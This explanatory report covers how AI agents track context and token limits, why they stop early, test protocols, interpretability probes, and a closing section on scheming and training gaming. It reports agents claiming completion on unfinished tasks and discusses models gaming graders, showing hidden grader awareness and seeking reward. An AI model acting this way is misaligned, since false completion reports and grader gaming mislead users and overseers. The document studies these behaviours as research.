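Anthropic also offers a clean-up process called dreaming for agents that run on its servers. It reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The original stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two. Dreaming was still a research preview in November 2026.

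Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that task completion rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that uses these agents for legal work. It doesn't give the starting rate, which could have been very low. Developers can let dreaming update memory automatically, but reviewing its changes first is safer because many later sessions may rely on them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which session wrote each memory and lets developers restore an earlier version.

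### Habit or expectation?

When an agent saves its findings just before a reset, it is often following an instruction, such as the one Anthropic's API adds with the memory tool, rather than anticipating the loss of its context.

Training can also make note-taking a habit. During their reinforcement learning, Luo and colleagues counted the runs in which the agent saved something beyond the required handoff, read it back and used it. The share of such runs rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. In the distillation study, the trained model scored 64.6% when the harness required a handoff and 62.6% when it didn't, so the behaviour evidently no longer depended on the requirement. Some commercial models also take notes without being asked, as the software company Cognition reported of Sonnet 4.5.

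None of this shows that the model expects to lose its context, because a learned routine of writing notes every few steps, or whenever a task looks long, would produce much the same results. To tell the two apart, a developer could give a model the same task with and without an announced reset, and not tell it to take notes in either case. A model that responds to the expected loss should save more as the reset approaches and less when its history will remain available, while one that follows a routine would take similar notes in both cases. A routine might also leave recent work unsaved if a reset came at an unusual point, so the harness should still ask for a note before it clears the context.

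## Finding and fixing agents that finish too early

An agent with an accurate counter, good notes and plenty of room can still stop with much of its job undone. *Early wrap-up* means finishing or cutting corners because the model believes it is near its limit. Engineers often call it "context anxiety". *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) traces that name to Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The name describes behaviour and doesn't have to mean that the model feels anything.

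### What Cognition and Anthropic saw

Cognition rebuilt Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that the new model raised Devin's planning performance by 18% and its overall test scores by 12%, but behaved differently enough that the company had to rethink the agent's design. Cognition gave the details in a longer post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, which Nolan (2025) covered for Fortune in *‘I think you’re testing me’*.

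As Sonnet 4.5 neared its context limit, it began summarising its work and making quicker decisions. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of context left. Its estimates of how many tokens it had left were consistently too low but very precise, so a developer could easily mistake them for readings from a counter.

To fix this, Cognition turned on the model's 1-million-token window, then in beta, but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens. The shortcuts stopped, and Cognition attributed this to the model no longer acting as if it were short of context.

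Sonnet 4.5's unprompted notes were more noticeable towards the end of its context window. Cognition concluded that it had to plan for when the model would summarise by itself and when the harness should step in. The model writes many of these notes just when it has started to hurry, which is a reason not to rely on them alone.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own coding harness. Compaction alone didn't fix it with Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic added context resets. The behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic then dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, describing the behaviour as gone and the resets as "dead weight".

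Compaction helped less than one might expect. It frees most of the window, so a model that responded only to how full its window was should have kept working. Perhaps the summaries included a plan to finish soon, or the model wrapped up before compaction began.

These are engineers' observations, and neither company published how often the behaviour occurred. Opus 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4.5 in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show what removed the behaviour.

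### What researchers have measured

Igbinedion and colleagues tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 4,095 for their largest puzzles. A panel of language models checked each attempt for statements that the task was too long for the tested model's limits. Such statements appeared in 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

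After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, these attempts were 15 percentage points less accurate than the others. When they succeeded, they used about 2,300 more tokens, an increase of 54%. Anthropic's API doesn't insert usage figures for Sonnet 3.7, so a model can evidently cite its limits as a reason for stopping without seeing a countdown.

According to the study, models give up because they overestimate the work. When asked afterwards how many tokens a solution had taken, they guessed 24% too high in attempts that cited limits and 19% too low in the rest. But a model may guess high because it has just called the task too long. Some of the reluctance may also be justified, since the longest solution needs about 41,000 tokens before any reasoning if each move takes ten tokens to write.

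In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on four models a tool for compacting their own history, a live usage figure and a warning as they neared the limit. At a 64,000-token limit, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly responded to the first warning by compacting, while Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged it and gave its final answer. Across all limits, Opus 5.5 compacted in only 4% of tasks, and at small limits it scored lower than when the harness compacted automatically. So Anthropic's good experience with Opus 4.5 doesn't guarantee that later models will keep working after a warning.

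Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" differently, to mean compacting while there is still plenty of space. Their prompt told models to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, at a 128,000-token limit, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% of the context and Opus 5.5 at 16%. Kimi and DeepSeek also scored about 8 points below the automatic harness without the instruction at limits of 128,000 tokens and above, while the other two models showed no comparable loss.

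### When the budget really is too small

A model may also stop early because its developer gave it a token budget too small for the task. Anthropic warns that a model with such a budget, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours, may refuse the task, reduce its scope, or stop with a partial result.

The example agent uses 186,000 tokens over 31 steps. With a budget of 20,000, it could take three steps and have 2,000 tokens left, too few for its report. Refusing the job is reasonable with so small a budget, and *BAGEN* shows that ending a hopeless run early can save a lot of tokens. Anthropic advises raising the budget before adjusting anything else. An agent can also refuse or finish early when its budget is large enough, if the client counts tokens twice.

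### Why else an agent might stop

If the budget is adequate and the counter is right, several explanations remain.

The model may finish too early because it learned to respond to a countdown by wrapping up. In *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, Kellogg (2025) guessed from Cognition's findings that Anthropic had trained the model to work the way Claude Code does, where old text disappears after a summary. If so, summarising near the limit would have been useful in training.

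The agent may wrongly estimate the total size of its window or how much of it has been used. The precise but low estimates that Cognition reported fit this explanation well. Cognition's remedy, a larger window, fits both explanations because it changes any usage figure the model receives as well as the actual space available.

A third possibility is that the agent learned *a habit from training runs* that were cut off by a cap or kept short by a penalty, as in the small models that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained. Devoto and colleagues suggest that penalties on long runs may explain Kimi K3's early compaction. *Compiled Agency* (2026), which had coding agents write programs that play games, found that most sessions ended after an amount of text typical of the model. Most of them stopped before the context was long enough to trigger compaction. The paper offers this pattern as a way to predict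 when agents stop, but doesn't claim to explain why they do.

*General decline in long contexts* can look similar. The search agents that Xia and colleagues studied gave up more often as their histories grew, even though their context windows still had room.

Finally, the agent may be wrong about being finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) found that when agents chose to end hard command-line tasks, the cause was often poor checking of their work.

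Agents often stop early even when context pressure seems an unlikely cause. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) tested five models on simulated business tasks and looked at runs where the agent submitted a final answer that failed. The share of these runs that had completed less than a quarter of the goals with over half the tool calls unused was 2.4% on the shortest tasks and 54.0% on the longest. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after finishing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls, before the harness had compacted anything.

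The explanations predict different results when a developer changes one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Higher stated allowance | No stated allowance | Shorter history, same allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned response to a countdown | Stops later | Early stopping mostly disappears | Still stops early |
| False belief about the window | Stops later if the model accepts the figure | Stops near the limit it assumes | Continues |
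| Habit from training | Little change | Little change | May continue |
| Decline in long contexts | Little change | Little change | Continues, with fewer errors |
| Wrong about being finished | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless someone lists the open work |

Habit and decline are the hardest causes to tell apart this way, but the agent's work just before it stops may help. An agent in decline should be forgetting facts, repeating failed searches or making errors it didn't make earlier, while one that stops out of habit may work competently right up to the end.

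### Replaying the same history

A developer can test these predictions by restarting a run from the same point with different stated allowances.

1. Rule out simpler causes. Check why the last response ended, whether the harness hit a cap, and whether the figure in the context matched real usage.
2. Choose a restart point several steps before the first sign of hurrying, such as a skipped test or a remark about space. Restore the files to that point as well. If the restart point is too late, the history will already contain the decision to finish.
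3. Make copies of the history that state different allowances. Change every earlier usage line to match, or the copy will contradict itself.
4. Make one copy with no figure at all, and another that replaces most of the history with a summary but states the original remaining allowance.
5. Give every copy the same real room, with enough to finish the task, and run each one about 20 times.
6. Record where each run stops, how many requirements a separate check finds complete, whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit, and whether its final message admits what is missing.

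Developers can't directly edit a figure that the API inserts. On Claude models with task budgets, they can change the countdown by changing the total, or remove it by omitting the budget. On models that get usage lines automatically, the closest substitute is to run the same model with a larger window, if one is available.

After step 20, the example agent has used 130,000 tokens, has 70,000 left and still needs 54,000. The copies could state that 70,000, 870,000 or 20,000 tokens remain, or give no figure. Suppose the agent stops early in 8 of 20 runs when told 70,000 and in 1 of 20 when told 870,000. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty, so the stated figure is probably responsible. If the agent stops early in 8 of 20 runs either way, something other than the stated figure is the cause.

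The copy that states 20,000 tokens instead tests how the agent handles running out. An agent that believes that figure should stop early, and the developer can see whether it uses its last tokens on the most important work and reports the rest as unfinished.

The final message needs its own check because agents often say they have finished when they haven't. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 71% of incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished. Reviewers found 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of them came from runs that had missed required outcomes. A developer who searches transcripts only for worries about tokens will miss these cases, as will the method Igbinedion and colleagues used.

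A small experiment in Wondering About AI's *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* comes close to a replay test. It sent 250 requests to Sonnet 4.5, covering five short tasks under different conditions. When the model was told it had about 500 tokens left but really had more, its answers were all still correct, although it planned less before writing code. An unannounced cap of 250 tokens cut off 82% of responses. Adding 150,000 tokens of filler did no measurable harm.

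A long conversation had a larger effect, but only on writing code from a specification. After 15 earlier exchanges about coding, 10% of those answers were correct, and after 25 none were. Some answers gave the required tests as prose instead of runnable code, without mentioning the change. The experiment had only five to ten runs per combination and tested single responses instead of long agent runs, so it doesn't contradict Cognition's report. But it shows why a replay should vary the history as well as the number.

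### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest fix to try is telling the model that the harness will compact its context. Anthropic warns that Claude may otherwise try to wrap up as it nears the limit, and provides a sample prompt that forbids stopping early "regardless of the context remaining".

The prompt costs only a few dozen tokens, but what it says about compaction has to be true. The sample also tells the model to keep going when its budget is nearly used up, which is bad advice if the budget is a real limit on spending. An agent that follows it may reach a hard cap without writing its report, or keep working on something hopeless. A prompt that separates the two limits would be safer:

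> The harness compacts your history automatically when the window fills, so a full window is no reason to stop. The whole job has a limit of 3 million tokens. When 50,000 remain, write your report and list anything unfinished.

The harness then has to show the model a count for the whole job.

Cognition's remedy is to give the agent a larger window than it uses. The larger window may cost nothing extra. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives one price per token across those models' whole window, so unused space is free. However, the agent can no longer tell from its usage figure when compaction is near. If the harness compacts at 200,000 tokens, the figure will still show 800,000 left, so the harness has to ask the agent to write a note before compacting. This remedy also requires a model that offers a larger window.

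*A larger task budget* helps if the old one was too small or the model starts wrapping up too soon. It also lets the agent use more tokens, and the countdown may do less to keep the agent focused.

*Context resets* add the most overhead of the four. Anthropic says they complicate coordination, use extra tokens and add delay. If a fresh agent needs three steps to read the handoff and check the files, each reset uses 18,000 of the example agent's tokens. Resets are also unlikely to help an agent that is responding to a task budget, because they don't add to that budget.

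None of these will help much when an agent wrongly concludes that it has finished. The harness can instead compare the result with the task list and send the agent any unfinished items. Just asking the agent to confirm that it has finished may not be enough. When GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 11 of 81 pages, the harness sent a neutral request for confirmation, and the model submitted a final answer again without doing any more work.

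Changing the harness can make a large difference to how many tasks an agent completes. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50 financial tasks in two harnesses, with the same reasoning setting. It completed 9 in their main harness and 42 in Codex. The tools, the route to the model and the handling of context all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

Developers who train their own models can also fine-tune them on successful solutions that never cite token limits. Igbinedion and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, using only puzzles with even numbers of disks. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of statements citing token limits fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one extra puzzle in 30. Accuracy rose more, from 3.3% to 30%, on small grid puzzles that weren't in the training data. Training like this could teach a model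 to stop mentioning limits without changing how it responds to them, so completed work is a better measure of success than what the model writes about its budget.

Any of these remedies can become unnecessary when the model changes, as the resets did. Anthropic first tried to simplify its harness by removing many parts at once, but couldn't tell which ones had mattered. It then removed one part at a time and checked the result. This is also a sensible way to retest these remedies on a new model.

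## Testing whether a model tracks its own limits or only reads the counter

The replay test can show that a stated figure makes an agent stop, but not how the agent would pace its work with no figure or with one that doesn't match its history. This matters when a counter breaks, because an agent with its own sense of length might notice the error, while one that only reads the number won't.

An agent that paces itself well could be getting its information in three ways:

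- It follows a number in its context.
- It infers how much it has used from visible clues, such as the number of tool results.
- It has a learned internal estimate, which training has built into its processing and which keeps up with the tokens as they accumulate.

The last two overlap, because a model computes everything from the tokens in its context and their positions, but they differ in what makes them inaccurate. Forty short tool results may look like more text than ten long ones, even if both add up to 120,000 tokens. A model that relies on clues such as the number of results should misjudge at least one of these histories, while a good internal estimate should be about right for both.

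| Source of information | No counter | False counter, same history | Same counter, longer history | Same length, fewer and longer results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the context | Pacing disappears | Follows the false figure | No change | No change |
| Visible clues | Rough pacing | Little change | Wraps up sooner | Misjudges the length |
| Learned internal estimate | Pacing continues | Little change | Wraps up sooner | No change |

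Real models may combine these, for instance by following a counter when there is one and falling back on clues when there isn't.

### How one model keeps within the width of a line

The best-understood case of a model tracking a limit involves line width, a much smaller limit than a context window. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Old emails, court rulings and source code often keep each line within a set number of characters. To predict such text, a model has to predict the line breaks too, although its input contains no character counts.

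In the study's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with its space, so the model should predict a line break. If the next word is "tin", the line comes to 46 and the word fits. The model does this in five stages:

1. *It counts the characters in the current line.* This is the job of several attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. They use the last line break as a starting point. In effect, each multiplies the number of tokens since then by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The combined output of five heads in the first layer already predicts the count well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 would be perfect). Eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.
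2. *It represents the count as a position on a curve.* The curve twists through six dimensions of the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes for each token. Ten overlapping features cover the curve. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to 45 to 65.
3. *It measures the line width.* At each line break, a similar process counts the characters in the line that has just ended.
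4. *It compares the two.* Other heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with slightly larger line widths. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads respond at different distances from the end, because a single head would give similar output with 5 and with 17 characters left.
5. *It checks whether the next word fits.* The model represents the characters remaining and the length of the predicted word in nearly perpendicular directions. A simple flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

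The characters left in a line are like a small budget, and the next word would use up some of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates both the characters left and the length of the next word, then uses the difference to decide whether the word fits, even though neither number appears in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses these quantities. Removing the part of the hidden state that carries the count made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the count at the end of the "aluminum" example with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

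The researchers could also disrupt the count by inserting text. The string "@@" appears in records of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the last line break. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" example while keeping the line the same length, some counting heads attended partly to it, and the model failed to predict the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly pairs common in code.

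### Why this doesn't settle the matter for context windows

A model can infer a line limit from the lengths of earlier lines, but nothing in an agent's history shows where its context window will end. Training also gives a model a huge amount of practice at breaking lines, with immediate feedback on every break, and probably far less practice at filling a context window.

The study also covered a much smaller scale, with counts of up to 150 characters. Probes of the early layers were typically off by about five, and the features became less precise as the count grew. An error of five in 150 is about 3%, and the same proportion of a 200,000-token window is over 6,000 tokens, enough for the example agent's entire report.

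A developer also can't assume that other models have the same skill, even for lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-wrapping test with open models and found that size alone didn't determine how well they did.

### Reading planned length from the hidden state

A *probe* is a simple formula or small network that researchers train to predict a quantity from a model's hidden state. If it predicts accurately on new examples, the hidden state contains information about that quantity.

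*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used probes to predict the length of a response before the model started writing it. Each probe was a small network that took the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt as input. In chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes' predictions correlated strongly with the real lengths. The correlation was weaker but still positive on a different set of prompts. Larger models within the same family generally gave better results.

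The models' own estimates were far worse. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of tokens in an answer before writing it, the estimates from models without chat training had almost no correlation with the real length, and those from most chat models were only slightly better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the real length came from a separate run in which the model wasn't asked for an estimate. Still, the gap was large enough to suggest that these models had information about length that they couldn't state as a number.

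A probe can look good just by learning typical lengths, so it needs simple baselines. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, compared theirs with two. One always guesses the median. The other predicts the total length at the end of the prompt and then counts down by one per token. These are the average errors, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Predictor of remaining length | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Long reasoning problems |
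|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70 | 151 | 188 |
| Countdown from the first estimate | 44 | 123 | 129 |
| Probe at every token | 37 | 110 | 131 |

The probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and beat the countdown by more than a token in 13. So the hidden state usually contains information beyond the first estimate. But some of that information may come from ordinary clues, such as the length and wording of the prompt. At the start of the answer on the grade-school problems, a formula that used only those two clues achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median.

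In another small model, Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often begins a correction. The estimate fell by about one token at comparable points elsewhere. This looks like the model revising its forecast, but the probe may have learned to associate "Wait" with longer answers.

These results cover only responses that ended naturally within 1,024 tokens, which excluded about a third of the answers to the long reasoning problems. An agent that works for hours generates far more tokens than that.

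### Reading and changing a progress signal

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for a signal of how far a model has got through its reasoning. They used two open reasoning models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, taking 30 problems from each of two mathematics datasets and generating five responses per problem. Every token got a label equal to its position divided by the total, so token 500 of 2,000 was labelled 0.25. They then fitted a list of weights, $\theta$, that predicts this label from the hidden state $h$ in the last layer:

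$$\hat{p} = \theta^{T} h.$$

This simple formula worked about as well on new problems as a small neural network. To test whether the signal matters, they added a multiple of $\theta$ to the hidden state as the model wrote, which raises the predicted progress:

$$h' = h + \alpha\theta, \qquad \hat{p}\,' = \hat{p} + \alpha\,\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 100$, the 32-billion-parameter model solved a seating problem correctly in 806 tokens of reasoning. Without the change, its reasoning still expressed doubt after 2,048 tokens. The altered model behaved as if it were further along in its reasoning and concluded sooner.

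It is less clear that the model normally uses this signal to decide when to stop. The last layer comes just before the choice of the next token, so adding $\theta$ might simply make concluding phrases more likely. Merzouk and colleagues ran a similar experiment in an earlier layer of Llama-3.1-8B and changed its average answer length from 227 tokens to anywhere between 155 and 283. They note that this shows the direction can control length, but not that the unaltered model uses it. They didn't test random directions for comparison.

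A probe may only be picking up on wording, because a model tends to restate the problem at the start of its reasoning and check its answer at the end. *ROM* (2026) tested for this with a related signal, the point at which Qwen3-8B's reasoning becomes redundant. A probe distinguished the tokens just before that point from those just after it with 85.9% accuracy. A classifier that used only short word sequences reached 63.4%, and one that used only position did no better than chance. The hidden state therefore seems to contain information beyond wording and position, at least about whether the useful reasoning is over.

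These signals may not last through a long run. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found that simple probes could recover progress, but less well on longer reasoning. More importantly, all of these probes concern how much more the model will write, which is part of the tokens it has yet to use. None of them shows a model tracking how much of its context window is left.

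### Estimates without a counter

Tests of what models know about themselves date back to at least 2024, when the Situational Awareness Dataset used questions and instructions to test whether models knew what they were and could act on that knowledge. It didn't cover long agent runs, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) ran a test closer to an agent's situation in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*. They took the histories of 29 real agent runs, cut them to at most 100,000 tokens, and removed every trace of a token count. They asked four models how long each history was, and which was larger of two blocks of text that differed in size by less than a factor of two. They then repeated the questions with a dashboard that listed the size of each block.

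| Model | Typical error in total length, no dashboard | With dashboard | Larger block identified, no dashboard | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 0% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 0% | 68% | 100% |

The zeros in the third column show only that the models can read a number. Without the dashboard, their estimates of total length barely correlated with the actual lengths. With an error of 43%, the example agent might think after 130,000 tokens that it had used 74,000 and take on far too much work, or think it had used 186,000 and stop early.

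The models compared the sizes of two blocks correctly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, but they couldn't reliably estimate token counts.

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Context Language Models*, using 50 prompts of different lengths. For longer prompts, the models kept giving the same few figures, such as 6,200 or 10,400 tokens. Shao and colleagues suspect that these figures come from counts in the training data more than from any measurement of the prompt. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the three models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. Cognition had reported the opposite error for Sonnet 4.5, which underestimated how much room it had left, so developers can't assume that models in the same family err in the same direction.

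Accuracy improved when the prompt included a true token count partway through, and improved more when the count came later. This makes sense if the model only has to estimate the length of the text after the last count. A model that misjudges that length by 40% would be off by 10% overall if it got a correct count three quarters of the way through. Seed-OSS gets no such correction for the token counts it writes.

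None of these tests included the newest models, such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

### Do models act on what they can estimate?

A model that gives poor estimates may still pace itself well. L1 kept fairly close to requested lengths without a running count. The evidence for agents is less encouraging. Xu and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash move old material out of its context and retrieve it later. The model solved 38 of 75 tasks with a dashboard showing the total token count and the age and status of each block, compared with 28 without the dashboard. It archived material 69 times and retrieved it 105 times with the dashboard. Without it, the model archived 255 times and retrieved only 57 times, so it evidently had trouble choosing what to remove. Because the dashboard also showed each block's age and status, the total count alone may not explain the difference.

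Training may improve this ability. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to manage its context, it also became better at recognizing, without a dashboard, when its context needed attention. This was a by-product, since the reward did not include these judgements. The model may have formed a better internal estimate or made better use of visible clues. Either improvement might be limited to one kind of task, as BAGEN's trained estimates largely were.

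When comparing what a model says with what it does, it matters when the question is asked. Igbinedion and colleagues asked for token estimates after each attempt, so what the model had just done could affect its answer. If the model is asked beforehand, its answer stays in the context and may influence the work.

### A protocol that separates stating from acting

A developer can avoid both problems by asking one copy of the model for an estimate and letting another copy work.

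1. Use a setup in which the harness supplies every figure. On Claude models that get automatic usage lines, the API would put the true count next to a false one. Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 without a task budget avoids this. Remove error messages and other text that reveals token counts.
2. Choose a task that can use any amount of room, such as checking as many files as possible for security problems and then writing a report. In every version, state once at the start that the whole job has a limit of 200,000 tokens. The real window should be much larger, so that nothing cuts a run off.
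3. Prepare two histories from this task, one of 70,000 tokens and one of 130,000. Combine each with no counter, a counter that shows 70,000 used and a counter that shows 130,000 used. Two of the six versions then have a false counter. Adjust earlier usage lines to match, and have the harness add the real number of new tokens as the run continues.
4. To test stating, ask some copies how many tokens they have used and how many remain. Then discard those copies.
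5. To test acting, let about 20 other copies of each version continue without asking them anything. Record how many tokens they use before starting the report.
6. Repeat the runs without a counter in two more ways. First, use a 130,000-token history with fewer, longer tool results. Second, keep the original history but raise the stated limit to 400,000.

An agent may stop sooner after a long history because of context rot or habit, which could be mistaken for tracking a limit. Raising the limit helps rule this out, because an agent that tracks its limit should do more work when the limit is higher.

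The results can also show how heavily a model relies on its counter. Suppose the agent uses another 48,000 tokens before starting its report when the history and counter are both at 130,000, and another 108,000 when both are at 70,000. If it uses 102,000 when the history is at 130,000 but the counter shows 70,000, changing the counter alone accounts for 54,000 of the 60,000-token difference, or 90%. In that case, the agent would start its report at 232,000 tokens, well over the limit.

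| Estimates without a counter | Pacing without a counter | Pacing with a false counter | What this would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Unrelated to the tokens used | Follows the false figure | The model only reads its counter |
| Rough, and worse when tool results are longer | Rough, with the same errors | Falls between the figure and the real length | It infers its usage from visible clues |
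| Accurate for both kinds of history | Accurate for both | Stays close to the real length | It has an internal estimate that it can also state |
| Poor | Accurate for both | Stays close to the real length | It has action-guiding self-knowledge that it can't state |
| Accurate | Unrelated to the tokens used | Follows the false figure | It has declarative self-knowledge that it doesn't act on |
| Any | Stops at the same point under both limits | Little effect | It stops because of habit or decline |

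A working counter is much more accurate than the estimates above, so following it isn't a mistake in itself. The developer should also check whether any copies remark that the counter's figure doesn't fit the history. A model that notices a 60,000-token discrepancy has some source of information besides the counter, even if it still follows the counter.

With an open model, a developer can also train a probe to predict the number of tokens used from the model's internal activations. An accurate probe would prove little, because the model already has information about each token's position. A stronger test is to change the internal signal for the token count during a run, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count, and see whether the agent starts its report earlier or later. Changes of the same size in random directions should not have this effect.

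## What this self-knowledge implies about models that game their training

An agent that paces itself well uses self-knowledge to guide its actions. A much more worrying model, which behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later, would do the same. It would have to know that it was in training and what the training rewarded, and choose its actions accordingly. This raises the question of whether teaching agents to act on token limits moves them towards gaming their training.

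### What scheming requires

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes training gamers from schemers. A *training gamer* is a model that understands how it is trained and aims to score well in that training. A *schemer* does this in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A coding agent that finds its grading script and tailors its code to that script could be a training gamer without being a schemer.

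Carlsmith discusses three requirements for scheming:

- *Situational awareness.* The model understands the process used to train it.
- *A beyond-episode goal.* It cares about something that happens after the episode, which is roughly the stretch of time that training pushes the model to optimize over.
- *An instrumental strategy.* It aims for reward during the episode because it expects this to help it gain power later.

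In "Scheming AIs" (2023), Joe Carlsmith put the chance of substantial scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods and varied long tasks to train a model that is goal-directed, situationally aware, and somewhat better than human level.

A model can know that 70,000 tokens remain without knowing anything about how it is trained or scored, so this knowledge falls well short of the first requirement. The second, a beyond-episode goal, is easier to misjudge in long-running agents. In CompactionRL, one final test determines the reward for the whole attempt, so the windows after a context reset are still part of the same episode. Writing a handoff note for those windows can look like pursuing a beyond-episode goal because the agent's present context will be gone by then. If a developer rewarded notes for helping with other tasks weeks later, the episode would include those tasks too.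 Carlsmith thinks training for long time horizons makes schemer-like goals more likely, and suggests shorter tasks as one way to reduce the risk.

### The case that it need not lead there

The reassuring argument has three premises:

1. Training rewards a model for acting on its token limit because this helps it finish the task.
2. The limit is a fact about a resource and not about the training process.
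3. Using that fact requires no aim beyond the task.

If all three are true, a model could become very good at pacing itself without getting any closer to scheming.

The first premise holds for the context window, because an agent that runs out of room can't write its report. It is weaker for stated budgets. When Lamb and colleagues trained agents with the Dual reward, an agent that overspent could keep working, with only a lower score as a penalty. It might learn from this to save the user's tokens or to avoid the penalty. Both lessons produce the same behaviour as long as something counts the tokens and scores the result.

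The second premise is mostly right, but a resource limit can also be part of the training process. The length cap that shaped the models of Zavidnyi and colleagues, for example, was a setting of the training run. A countdown could also reveal whether a model is in training. If usage lines in a certain format appeared only in training, a model could learn to treat them as a sign that it was being graded. Using the same format in training and in the finished product avoids this.

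The third premise is the strongest. L1 can fit its reasoning to a requested length using only a learned link between the number in the prompt and a way of working. An agent that deliberately plans its token use needs only the aim of finishing its task.

These premises show that a model can learn to pace itself without moving towards scheming, but they don't rule out that training on budgets also encourages a broader habit.

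Tight budgets might discourage scheming. A schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as working out why a good score serves its long-term goal and checking for chances to escape. Carlsmith suggests that time pressure could make this extra reasoning a greater disadvantage. Under L1's exact-length reward, 500 tokens of such reasoning would lower the reward by 0.15 for an answer that would otherwise hit its target length. The reasoning would raise the expected reward only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points.

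But only reasoning that the model writes down uses up its token budget. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This happened even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

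### The case that the habit spreads

An agent that trains on hundreds of tasks, each with its own limits, could learn to look for whatever facts about its run determine its score and act on them, rather than learn a separate trick for each task. These facts include how many tokens remain, but also what a hidden test contains, whether a monitor is present, and what gets a high score from the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. Training doesn't separate facts about resources from facts about grading. If the agent correctly guesses what the grader rewards, it gets a high score, so training doesn't correct the habit.

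*Physics of RL*, a post that works through a toy mathematical model, explains why variety in training might matter. In the model, an agent can approach each task either by reasoning about how to get reward or by using a skill specific to that task. Practice on one task also strengthens the same approach on others. Suppose the habit of reasoning about reward carries over at a tenth of its strength. If these effects simply add up, as the post assumes, each task's share of practice is

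$$1 + 0.1\,(N-1)$$

times what it would be alone, where $N$ is the number of tasks. That is 1.9 times for ten tasks and 10.9 times for a hundred. A habit that starts out very rare can therefore win if the training is varied enough. This depends on the habit being useful on average and carrying over at least as well as the specific skills do. The post also leaves out penalties for long reasoning, which are exactly what budget training adds.

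Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Developers who want reliable pacing therefore face a trade-off, because varying the budget is the suggested way to stop a model from getting stuck on one length, but it could also favour reward-seeking. However, changing the budget in a familiar task adds much less variety than introducing a new kind of task.

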